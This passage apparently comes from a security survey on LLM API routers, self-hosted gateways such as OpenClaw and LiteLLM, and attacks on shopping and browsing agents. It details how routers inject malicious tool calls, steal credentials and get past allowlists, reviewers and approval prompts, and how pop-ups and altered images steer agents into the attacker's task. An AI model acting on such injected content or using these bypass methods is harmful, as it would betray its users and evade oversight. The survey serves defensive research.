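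The study can't show whether paid routers are more or less likely to tamper than free ones. One of the 28 paid routers did (3.6%), compared with 2% of the free ones, but a sample of 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

The sample also covers only part of the market. Two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api, account for most of the free routers, and most of the whole collection comes from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Liu and colleagues did not test enterprise or invitation-only services, and they mention OpenRouter and LiteLLM only as background. A company using one of those can infer very little about its own risk from the 2% figure. The credential figures are also uncertain because the thief may have operated a router further along the chain.

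### Leaked keys and decoy routers

Even an honest router operator can expose customers' traffic by using somebody else's key or router upstream. Whoever controls a shared key can read the traffic sent with it. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequent. Other people used it for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4, including more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of routers had used the key.

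The researchers also set up decoy routers, some with known weaknesses on 20 domains and others with weak passwords at 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses, some of which were probably routine scanning. Real agent traffic arrived later because others had added the decoys to their own router chains. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens of traffic, which contained 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines.

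The owner of a decoy could have inserted a shell command in any of the 440 sessions. In 401 (91%), the agent was in auto-approve mode, so the command would have run without anyone confirming it. People whose traffic reaches a badly secured router may be less careful than most, so the share of all Codex users who auto-approve commands could well be lower. The sessions were real, and their users had no way to know that their traffic had reached a stranger's server. The researchers kept only totals and scrambled identifiers.

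### A later test with no confirmed injections

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests and confirmed no injections.

This is compatible with the earlier study. If 9 in 428 routers inject code, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of containing none of them. The two samples also come from different markets. Wu and colleagues included only routers with an English interface, payment by card or PayPal, and a minimum deposit of $15 or less. They sent separate requests and executed nothing that came back, so they would have missed a router that tampers only with auto-approved agent sessions.

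The researchers did find that four routers returned tool calls when the request had switched tool calls off, which the providers' own APIs never did. One router returned 24 of the 30 calls, and all 30 named a dummy tool that does nothing. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, they got none. They can't say whether the routers added the calls, failed to pass on the restriction or mistranslated the response. An agent program should still reject any call to a tool that its request did not permit, which is easy to check.

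Five routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. A fixed surplus could mean that the router adds hidden instructions to every request, or only that it counts tokens differently. Added instructions may lead the model to produce different tool calls, in which case the router wouldn't need to alter them in the response.

### From a delivered call to an executed one

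Liu and colleagues built a research router called Mine that carries out all four kinds of attack. They tested each attack with 1,000 requests from each of four agents: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. The altered tool call reached the agent in a valid format in 100% of the basic injection tests and 99.6% of the tests where the router swapped a package name. None of the agents checked whether the response matched what the provider had sent.

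These figures measure delivery, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading them as execution rates. A permission prompt or sandbox may still stop a call after it arrives.

Donghao Fu and colleagues followed the calls further in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, published in July 2026. They describe a model's response as a pair,

r = ⟨r_text, r_action⟩,

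where r_text is the explanation that the developer reads and r_action contains the tool calls that the agent program carries out. Nothing forces the two to agree. A router can change the action and leave the explanation alone, or change both. Fu and colleagues tested these methods, which they call injection levels:

- Response substitution discards the provider's response and delivers only a malicious tool call, with no explanation.
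- Response append keeps the explanation and the original calls, then adds a malicious call. The agent still does everything the text describes, plus something that the text leaves out.
- Polished injection inserts the malicious action and rewrites the explanation to fit, so that the text and the action agree again.

At a fourth level, the router has a model regenerate the whole response with the malicious call included, so there is no edited passage for a reviewer to spot.

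Their test framework, SIDEL, records an agent's normal run on a task, then replays the same model responses with exactly one altered, so that a difference in the agent's behaviour comes from the alteration and not from the model's randomness. The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, writing buggy code, stealing data and attacking the software supply chain. They inserted each call once into each of three bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 injections per setting.

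The defence success rate is the share of injected calls that the agent program denies before execution. It was 0% for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode at all four levels. In the main experiment, all four agents were in modes that approve every call, so this result is hardly surprising, but settings with restrictions also scored 0%. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through an instruction to the model, and the router adds its call after the model has finished. Modes with a model-based reviewer failed too. The reviewer's requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them as well.

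Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person confirms calls, so they didn't measure how often people would catch an injected command. When agents worked without a person, every injected command that reached them was executed, in every mode tested. The exact numbers come from only three tasks and one run per combination, but a result of 0% across so many settings is unlikely to depend on the choice of tasks.

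The damage may also be hard to notice afterwards. Across four models used with Claude Code, injection lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. The bug will often be fixed despite the injection, so a developer who checks only the fix may miss the damage.

Luo and colleagues tested a subtler change, in which the router inserts a security weakness into otherwise correct code. On bug fixes for the web framework Django, the code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of the altered runs and 10.5% of normal ones. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. The public tests check whether the program works, so passing them would not alert a developer to the weakness.

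### Filters on the developer's side

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that developers can install without help from a provider. They tested them on synthetic commands, so the results are better evidence about the filters' logic than about their performance against real routers.

One defense was a policy gate, which uses an allowlist to block shell commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 attack samples and wrongly blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, all because they used mirror sites missing from the list. But an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, either by hosting the malicious program on a permitted site or by placing a script on the machine for a harmless-looking command to run later.

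Fu and colleagues found that a similar allowlist did far worse, stopping only 30.8% to 44.1% of injected calls even though the attacker made no special effort to evade it. The difference comes mostly from the test samples. Liu and colleagues used only downloads and package installs, the two kinds of call the gate inspects. The 400 calls in SIDEL include new files and edits that introduce a bug, and these need not contain a site or package name.

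The gate also has to block calls when it fails. Claude Code lets users add such a check as a hook, but Crosley points out that if the hook crashes or times out, the call continues through the normal permission process, and in auto-approve mode it runs. A typo in the hook's file path can disable the gate without warning.

A model-based reviewer with its own direct connection to a provider did somewhat better than the allowlist in most of the SIDEL tests. It stopped between 39.1% and 64.4% of malicious calls, depending on the reviewing model and the injection level. The reviewer never inspected edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 samples, so even a perfect one would have missed about 12%. Some models also blocked many harmless calls. When Kimi 2.7 Code reviewed polished injections, more than half of the calls it blocked were harmless.

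Defences designed for prompt injection also work poorly here. On a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, four of them reduced the success rate of Luo and colleagues' attack from 74.6% to between 45.6% and 52.9%. They also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 87.2% to between 37.9% and 71.9%.

Anomaly screening, the second defence that Liu and colleagues tested, scores each returned tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or unusually random arguments. It flagged 89.0% of plain injections, but only about half of the injections that used a swapped package name or a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of benign calls.

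That false alarm rate matters more than it may seem, because nearly all calls are honest. Suppose a router alters one call in 1,000. Among 100,000 calls, 100 are altered and the screening flags 89 of them. It also flags 6.7% of the 99,900 honest calls, or about 6,693. The share of alarms that are real is then

89 / (89 + 6,693) ≈ 1.3%.

If a router altered one call in 1,000, a developer would have to investigate about 76 alarms to find one altered call. That rate is only an example, since no study has measured how often malicious routers alter calls in ordinary use. If the router altered one call in ten, about 60% of the alarms would be real, but an operator who wants to stay in business has every reason to tamper rarely. At one in 1,000, setting the screening to a false alarm rate of 1% raises the share of real alarms to about 4%, but the screening then detects only 43.5% of plain injections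 and almost no swapped packages.

The third defence is a log on the developer's machine that records each request and response, along with the router's address. It doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident it helps establish which sessions and credentials passed through a bad router. Each entry takes only about 1.26 kilobytes. The developer should remove secrets from the requests before storing them, because an attacker could otherwise steal them from the log.

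### Signed responses

All of these filters check whether a command looks dangerous. A digital signature would let the client check whether the command is the one the provider sent. The provider creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Email providers already use a similar scheme, called DKIM, so that a receiving server can tell whether a message changed on the way. Liu and colleagues propose signing model responses in the same way, with a signature that covers the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the response ended and a random number chosen by the client to prevent a router from reusing an old response.

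Signing the exact bytes of a response would cause constant false alarms, because honest routers reorder fields, change spacing and reassemble streamed messages. Luo and colleagues designed a scheme called sign-c that first reduces each response to a standard form containing only the ordered tool calls and the reason the response ended. What the provider signs is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩.

Here s identifies the session and t the turn. The request is q, and c is the part of the response that leads to actions. The function κ converts each to its standard form, and H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. A small program on the developer's machine calculates the same four values from what arrived and lets the agent act only if they match the signature. It also signs outgoing requests, so a router can't secretly add instructions to them either.

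A router could remove the signature and claim falsely that the provider doesn't sign. The developer's program must therefore know in advance which providers sign and which public keys they use. It can fetch this information directly from the provider or receive it with its installation files. The program then treats a missing signature as an attack, so the router can only refuse service, which the developer will notice. In Luo and colleagues' tests on new-api, the scheme rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time.

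A valid signature shows that the tool call came from the provider in answer to this particular request, but not that the call is safe. If an instruction planted on a web page leads the model to make a harmful call, the provider will sign it like any other. Sign-c also leaves the explanation that the developer reads unsigned, so a router could still change it to make a genuine call look like something else.

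Signing does not stop a router from stealing secrets. The router receives the agent's request, including its passwords and source code, before it reaches the provider, and copying it leaves every signature valid. Hiding the content requires encryption that the router cannot undo. Luo and colleagues add this as a separate layer that encrypts the body of each message between the developer's machine and the provider, leaving only the routing information readable.

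No major provider is known to sign its tool calls. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, and Luo and colleagues described the same gap in May. A user's *Feature request* on OpenAI's developer forum asks for a link or signature proving that the company returned a particular output. Wu and colleagues reported in November that the router APIs they had tested did not support such schemes.

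Some smaller services do sign their responses, which protects an agent only if something checks the signature before the tool call runs. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every EigenAI response that covers the model, the prompt and the output. EigenLabs joins these parts without separators, so the signature alone does not establish where the prompt ends and the output begins. Phala's *verify signature* documents a gateway that issues a signed receipt for each response. Ordinary programs ignore the receipt, so the user has to install a separate verifier.

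### Routers in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues built a router, AEGIS, that needs no change by the provider. It handles messages inside an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read or modify. The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

Isolation helps the developer only if the enclave is running the right program. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs a statement containing it, called an attestation. A small program on the developer's machine compares this fingerprint with the expected one and sends no prompt or credential until they match. The encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. The operator's ordinary software still checks accounts, chooses a provider and handles billing, but it receives only encrypted messages and usage figures. It can't redirect messages to the operator's own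 server, because the permitted destinations are part of the code the developer has checked.

An attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is trustworthy, so somebody has to read it. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles messages to 851 lines and made the build reproducible, so anyone can compile the published source and confirm that it gives the same fingerprint. To test whether such an audit is practical, they planted ten flaws in the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, and a malicious author would try to hide a flaw better than the researchers did.

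All four kinds of attack worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The enclave has no function for rewriting tool calls, so a hidden trigger can't cause a rewrite, and the operator can't see the plaintext to search it for secrets. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary process running the same code. It added 183 milliseconds to a four-megabyte request. Both delays are small compared with a model call, which takes about a second.

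The operator still learns the size and timing of messages. A streamed response arrives a few characters at a time, and an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from the lengths of the pieces, which AEGIS doesn't disguise. Xie and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, and their prototype protects a single router, so it would not secure the other routers in a chain.

| Measure | Who has to adopt it | Rewritten tool calls | Copied secrets |
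|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Developer | Blocks unlisted sites and packages; an informed attacker gets past | No protection |
| Signed responses | Provider and developer | Detects any change to a signed call | No protection |
| Signed responses with encrypted message bodies | Provider and developer | Detects any change to a signed call | Hides the message body from the router |
| Attested router | Router operator and developer | Prevents the operator from changing calls | Hides the message body; sizes and timing stay visible |
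| Direct connection | Developer | No router on the path | No router on the path |

Router operators who inject code have no reason to install AEGIS. It would mainly help honest operators prove that they are honest, and customers could then refuse routers without an attestation. Signing has a similar incentive problem, because providers would do the work to benefit customers who buy through somebody else.

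For now, connecting directly to the provider is the only complete protection a developer can adopt alone, and Crosley recommends it wherever possible. Otherwise, he advises against using auto-approve mode with any router the developer doesn't control, and recommends keeping secrets out of prompts and files that the agent reads. If a developer later doubts a router, they should replace every credential that has passed through it, because someone may have copied the credentials without changing any messages.

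## OpenClaw and LiteLLM: flaws in gateways that users run themselves

Developers who don't trust an unknown operator can run a gateway themselves. No stranger then handles their plaintext messages, but the developers depend on the gateway's code and have to keep it up to date. In 2026 the maintainers of two such gateways, OpenClaw and LiteLLM, fixed flaws that let someone other than the operator choose where the gateway sent its credentials.

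LiteLLM is a model router, so it holds the keys for model providers. OpenClaw has a control gateway, which passes the user's commands and settings to an agent on the user's machine. Someone who steals an OpenClaw token can therefore run up a bill for model use and also give orders to the agent, which may read the user's messages and run programs on the machine.

### How a link could steal OpenClaw's token

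OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source personal assistant. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), more than 100,000 developers were using it by the start of February 2026, and it can have access to WhatsApp, Slack and the whole computer. Users can manage it through a web page called the Control UI. Once a user signs in, the browser stores a token, a secret string that proves to the gateway that the page may send it commands.

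CVE-2026-25253 resulted from three things the page did when it loaded:

1. It read a gateway address from the link that had opened it and saved this as the new setting.
2. It connected to that address at once, without asking the user.
3. It included the stored token in its first message.

depthfirst, a security company, notes that each step is safe in isolation. Together they meant that an attacker could put the address of their own server in a link and receive the token of anyone who clicked it. A malicious website could also open the link in a background window.

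### Why local gateways were also vulnerable

Most users run OpenClaw so that only programs on the same computer can connect to it. According to GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), this didn't protect the token because the user's own browser connected to the attacker's server, and refusing incoming connections from the internet doesn't block outgoing ones.

The attacker now had a token but could not reach the gateway from outside, so depthfirst's researcher used a second flaw. A website's code runs in the visitor's browser, which is on the same computer as the gateway. Browsers normally limit how one site can interact with another, but they do not apply this rule to WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages. Instead, the browser sends a header called Origin that identifies the site trying to connect, and the server has to accept or reject the connection.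 OpenClaw's server did not check the header, so the attacker's page could connect to the local gateway and sign in with the stolen token.

By default, OpenClaw required the user's approval before running dangerous commands, and users could also have it run shell commands in a container, isolated from the rest of the machine. But the stolen token had the permissions needed to change both settings through the gateway. The attacker's page used it to turn off the approval prompts, move command execution out of the container, and then send a command. According to depthfirst, this took milliseconds and did not require the user to type or approve anything.

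The final command went straight to the gateway and did not come from a model, so a text guardrail would have had nothing to inspect.

The attack worked against any installation where a user had signed in to the Control UI. A count of OpenClaw gateways reachable from the internet would therefore miss most of the vulnerable ones.

### Severity and the January fix

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenClaw released the fix in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January. This was two days before depthfirst published its account. The page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting to it.

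In MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), CISA noted on 3 February that a working demonstration existed and rated the possible technical impact as total, but judged that attackers could not automate the attack. A day later, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. It advised users who had visited untrusted sites with a vulnerable version to replace their tokens. It also recommended a separate browser profile for the Control UI, which is useful because the everyday profile would then hold no token for a malicious link to send.

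The confirmation prompt keeps the token from being sent without the user's approval, but a user may still approve the wrong address. OpenClaw's advisory, which GCVE reproduces, describes only this prompt as the fix and does not mention the Origin header. Without a check on that header, a website could still take over a local gateway using a token stolen some other way, perhaps from a backup.

### How LiteLLM sent out its provider keys

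An organisation that runs LiteLLM can give its users virtual keys, which work only on its own proxy server. The proxy keeps the real provider keys and adds one when it forwards a request. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes how any user who could sign in to the proxy could obtain those real keys. The user added a setting to a request to replace the provider's address with that of a server they chose, and LiteLLM sent the stored key there with the request. The user could also direct requests at internal services that only the proxy could reach.

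LiteLLM checked requests for such settings against a denylist, a list of parameters that users may not send. The list omitted some sensitive parameters, and the check missed listed ones in some parts of a request. If the check covers only top-level fields, a user can put a forbidden parameter inside a permitted field, and the code that later unpacks that field will still apply it. Users could also put values in the URL path or in form data, where brackets in a field's name indicate nesting. Cursor's command check had much the same weakness, because it missed syntax that the shell could interpret.

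LiteLLM had been extending this list for two years. OSV's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024) records the original flaw, in which a user could put a new address in a chat request and receive the OpenAI key. The fix rejected the address only at the top level of a request. In April 2026 LiteLLM extended the check to a user configuration field that could contain an address. The release notes for version 1.84.0 list two more parameters added to the check. All of these changes came before the fixes for CVE-2026-84377, so each had left other ways to bypass the check.

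### Attackers tried the nested version

Attackers were using a nested parameter before those fixes. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 requests to its decoy LiteLLM servers from 21 IP addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. All but 17 of the requests used a feature that lets an administrator test the connection to a model. The feature accepts the provider's address nested inside another field, which the 2024 check did not cover.

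These requests also exploited a LiteLLM feature that lets an administrator enter the name of an environment variable containing a key instead of the key itself. The attackers named the variable containing the proxy's master key, which controls the whole gateway. A vulnerable proxy would look up the key and send it to the attackers' server. Zenity Labs reproduced this on three versions, the latest being 1.82.0, and found that version 1.83.14 rejected such references.

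The attack worked only if the proxy had no master key or still used the example key from LiteLLM's documentation. A proxy without a master key accepted any login, so attackers had no master key to steal but could still request other variables. Requests to decoys show that attackers were searching for this weakness, but they don't show how many real proxies lost keys. On 18 October, HOL, a site that tracks flaws in AI tools, listed no known exploitation of CVE-2026-84377 itself.

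CVE-2026-84377 has a severity of 6.5, well below the OpenClaw flaw. The attacker needs an account, and the flaw exposes secrets without directly letting anyone change data or stop the service. The score does not account for how many provider keys a proxy holds, so it could greatly understate the loss to a company whose teams all share one proxy.

### Nine fixed releases and eleven advisories

LiteLLM fixed the flaw separately in nine release lines, from 1.88 (in version 1.88.6) to 1.96 (in version 1.96.2). Published sources differ on which versions are affected. Crosley found that the page in LiteLLM's repository lists only versions before 1.94.0, so someone running 1.95.0, which needs the update to 1.95.1, could wrongly conclude they were safe.

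Upgrading is a better remedy than the three workarounds that LiteLLM's advisory also suggests: turning off a setting that lets users supply connection details, giving keys only to trusted people, and blocking the dangerous parameters before they reach the proxy. Crosley read the code of an affected version and found that the first is not enough, because the setting is off by default and having it off only activates the incomplete check. A filter in front of the proxy would have to search nested fields, which LiteLLM's check failed to do.

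The first fixes came out on 9 August 2026, and the advisory followed on 26 August. The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA) added it to its vulnerability database on 1 October, so anyone who relied only on that database would have learned of the flaw more than seven weeks after the first fixes. PyPA added eleven LiteLLM entries that day, including this one. All eleven were already public, nine of them since June.

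Another of the eleven, CVE-2026-59823, covers the user-configuration field that LiteLLM fixed in April. Two concern the proxy's support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. One is a login flaw, and the other lets a caller make the proxy send requests to addresses it should not contact. The other seven include a guardrail bypass on some routes and flaws in administrator keys, single sign-on and session expiry.

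Crosley calculates that versions from 1.97.0 onwards are outside the affected ranges of all eleven. Those versions include 1.107.0, the malicious release from October.

### Other LiteLLM flaws in 2026

The eleven entries are only part of the year's list. One of the most serious flaws let an attacker without an account put database commands in the header that normally carries a user's key, and LiteLLM would run them while checking the key. NixOS, which tracks flaws in the software it distributes, rates this flaw 9.3 and links to CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.7.

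Ordinary users could also gain privileges they should not have had. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2600* (2026) describes a flaw that let users change their own role, because the proxy checked whose account they were editing but not which fields they changed. Obsidian Security combined three flaws to turn a low-privilege account into an administrator account and then run code on the server. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* warns that companies that had upgraded to versions 1.83.7 to 1.83.13 to fix a different flaw were still vulnerable to this attack.

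In March, LiteLLM reported that its proxy could copy a request's API keys into its logs if a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request it had checked. Administrators with access to spending records could then read the keys.

In *August Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer count 79 security fixes that month, 23 of them to protect credentials and other private data. The count may be high partly because LiteLLM was searching more thoroughly, having hired auditors and started paying for vulnerability reports after the March compromise. More flaws remained, and on 23 November LiteLLM announced that fixes were on the way after a review by the security company Trail of Bits.

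LiteLLM now also releases fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. It argues that attackers with AI agents can quickly work out a flaw from a public patch. Organisations with access to the private releases get time to upgrade, but everyone else unknowingly runs the vulnerable version for longer.

### Rules for gateways that hold credentials

In both main cases, an attacker who lacked a credential got a program that held it to send it to the wrong place. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. Docker's credential proxy had the same problem when a changed kit redirected a user's key. Anyone who could get a user to open a web page could attack OpenClaw, but exploiting LiteLLM's flaw required a valid login.

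A gateway should store each credential with the address that may receive it, and never send it anywhere else. In LiteLLM, this would have protected the provider keys even when the denylist missed a parameter, because the proxy would not have attached a stored key to a request for a new address. Users who need a different provider could supply their own key. In OpenClaw, the Control UI could save a separate token for each gateway, so it would have no token to send if a link directed it to an unknown gateway. Zenity Labs also recommends a network filter that limits the proxy to approved hosts, which helps when the gateway's own check fails.

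A token should permit only what its holder needs. The stolen OpenClaw token could change the agent's settings and approval rules, which isn't necessary just to chat with the agent. A narrower token would have prevented a thief from turning off the protections, but the thief could still have asked the agent for the user's messages. Narrower permissions would have done little against CVE-2026-84377, because the attack used an ordinary model request, which any virtual key is meant to allow. Crosley therefore advises operators to treat every virtual key as a credential for the provider keys behind it.

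The limits also have to work. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a list of routes that was meant to restrict a key but instead gave it access that its owner's role did not allow.

A gateway that accepts WebSocket connections should check the Origin header against a list of its own pages. In OpenClaw's case, this would have stopped the attacker's page from connecting to a local gateway, although the token would still have leaked. The check gives much less protection to a gateway on the open internet, because an attacker can connect with their own program and set the header to any value.

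The channel that carries commands should not be able to change the settings that restrict those commands. OpenClaw's approval prompts and container offered no protection once the attacker could turn them off through the gateway. LiteLLM had a similar flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) describes a route through which any signed-in user could change the proxy's configuration and make it load their own Python code. Version 1.83.0 fixed this.

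Requiring an administrator role, as LiteLLM should have done there, does not stop an attacker who has stolen an administrator's token. Keeping such settings in a file that the gateway can read but not write is safer, much as NVIDIA recommends for an agent's configuration files. The owner then has to log in to the machine to change them, which is inconvenient for anyone who manages the agent from a phone, but approval and sandbox settings should rarely need to change.

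## Shopping and browsing agents: misleading content visible in images

A seller on a shopping site chooses the picture in a product listing, but has no access to an agent's gateway or shell. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) showed that editing one such picture could change which product an agent selected. The experiment is a small part of the paper's benchmark of attacks on shopping agents, StakeBench, which otherwise uses text.

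### One altered picture among three

The researchers asked an agent to search a test shop for Diet Pepsi and select the best option. The shop offered packs of 8, 12 and 15. The agent, BrowserUse, is an open-source program that lets a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5, operate a web browser.

With the original pictures, the agent usually chose the 12-pack and seldom the 15-pack. The researchers then edited only the picture of the 15-pack, adding invented bestseller badges and other false signs of popularity and quality, without changing the page's text or layout. In a third condition, they kept the edited picture and added ratings, with a low one for the 15-pack. They ran each condition 30 times.

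| Pack selected | Original picture, no ratings | Altered picture, no ratings | Altered picture, with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack of 12 | 21 runs (70.00%) | 6 runs (20.00%) | 19 runs (63.33%) |
| Pack of 8 | 6 runs (20.00%) | 1 run (3.33%) | 4 runs (13.33%) |
| Pack of 15 (altered) | 3 runs (10.00%) | 23 runs (76.67%) | 7 runs (23.33%) |

With thirty runs, the estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for how often the agent chose the 15-pack is 3% to 26% with the original picture, 59% to 88% with the altered one, and 12% to 41% once the page showed ratings. The altered picture therefore clearly changed the agent's choices, and the ratings clearly weakened the effect.

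It is less certain whether the ratings removed the effect altogether. Wang and colleagues conclude that they did not, because 23.33% is more than 10%. But the intervals for those two figures overlap widely, and the two conditions differ in both the picture and the ratings. The experiment lacks a condition with the original picture and the low rating. Without the badges, the agent might almost never pick a badly rated 15-pack, in which case 23.33% still reflects a large effect, or it might pick one about a quarter of the time, in which case the badges no longer had an effect.

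The intervals also cover only these three packs and this one agent. The public StakeBench repository lists no materials for the image experiment, so others would have to rebuild it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a better design, a test shop that randomises the positions, attributes and badges of products so that researchers can measure the effect of each separately.

StakeBench's indirect text attacks, which mostly use planted reviews, succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the agent program and the model. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 76.67% image figure. A text attack succeeds when the agent carries out a particular harmful action, such as posting the user's address in a review, which it would be very unlikely to do without an attack. The image figure is the share of selections that went to one particular product out of three, and that product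 received 10% of selections without an attack. The text attacks also covered 12 product categories and four combinations of agent and model.

### Deception without a command

The altered picture made false claims about a product, and the agent relied on them when picking the best option, as the user had asked. Wang and colleagues treat this as a visual form of indirect prompt injection, although the picture contained no instruction conflicting with the user's.

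That makes it much harder to detect. A guardrail against prompt injection typically looks for text addressed to the model, or for a request that the user did not make. Text recognition could extract the word "bestseller" from the picture, but honest listings use the same word. A reviewer that compares each action with the user's request would also approve, because the user did ask for a pack of Diet Pepsi. Catching the lie would require the 15-pack's real sales figures, which only the shop has.

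Invented popularity, which researchers call social proof, also works on human shoppers. They class it as a dark pattern, a deceptive design that steers people towards something they did not want. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) generated 600 web tasks containing dark patterns and collected 100 more from real websites. On the generated tasks, the patterns worked on six agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts and on people in 31.0%. The gap was widest for social proof, at 60.0% to 94.1% for the agents and 17.7% for people. The agents never reached the unwanted result on versions of the same pages without the patterns, so ordinary mistakes do not explain the difference.

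Most of these patterns were in a page's wording and layout, so the figures are only indirect evidence about product pictures. Cuvin and colleagues also report that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible, though GPT-5 fell for somewhat fewer patterns than the older GPT-4o.

An agent whose choice has been manipulated can appear to perform better. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents that had to choose one item from a list in shopping, food-ordering and travel apps. It planted text in product titles, product pictures or both, and one variant altered the picture without adding text. Much of the planted text used familiar injection techniques, such as telling the model to disregard what came before, so the benchmark does not measure deception alone.

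DIBench has a better baseline than the Diet Pepsi experiment. It pairs every altered screen with a clean one and counts an attack as successful only if the agent picks the attacker's item on the altered screen and not on the clean one. On screens from commercial apps, this happened in 45.8% of runs. The share of runs in which the agent chose any item at all rose from 42.0% to 72.4%. The agents were exploring less and settling on the attacker's item sooner, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would have mistaken the attack's effect for an improvement.

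### Pop-ups that give instructions

Other attackers put a command on the screen. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) describes pop-ups that most people would recognise as suspicious and ignore. Each began with a short summary of the user's task, to make it seem relevant, followed by instructions on where to click and an "OK" button. The researchers added the pop-ups to 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared.

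The attack depended on the pop-ups' wording. An agent running GPT-4 Turbo and working only from screenshots clicked the standard pop-ups 93.3% of the time and blank ones 2.4% of the time. But the standard pop-ups required the attacker to know the user's request. When another model had to guess the request from the screen, the click rate fell to 53.9%.

That test ended when the agent clicked, but *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the agent would go on to upload a private file, delete data or send a message for the attacker. Its 306 cases use imitations of five services. The attacker's instructions appeared in pop-ups on the shopping, travel and news sites, and in chat messages and emails on the other two services. For four of the eight agents tested, the table shows the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

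| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, controlling a computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, controlling a computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, controlling a browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, controlling a browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

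The same Sonnet 3.7 model did far worse against pop-ups as a browser agent. The browser agents also had access to the page's code, where the planted instruction appeared as ordinary text, and they lacked the extra protections in Anthropic's software for controlling a computer. The two groups also ran different test cases, so the result doesn't show that screenshots are safer than text.

Attacks worked best when they resembled the user's task. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, and in 16.67% when asked only for a summary. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with planted text. An instruction to buy a different product succeeded in 70.83% of BrowserUse runs if the product was in the category the user wanted, and in 30.56% if it was not. A false badge on a suitable product fits the user's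 task even more closely.

### Newer models and less obvious pop-ups

The 2024 and 2025 rates no longer describe leading models. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reran a sample of VPI-Bench on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents started to follow a pop-up in 1 of 30 runs and an email or chat message in 5 of 20. In most of those 5, they opened the site where they had been instructed to send data, and a real login page stopped them. No agent typed in a password or key.

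These samples are small, so the true rate for emails and messages could be anywhere from 11% to 47%. A model that resists pop-ups also may not resist other attacks. In the same study, Saban planted hostile instructions in files that coding agents load before starting work, and the most effective version succeeded in all 40 runs with Sonnet 4.6.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. It covered coding agents and other tool-using agents as well as those that operate a computer. Attackers could read the whole conversation, which made their task easier. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

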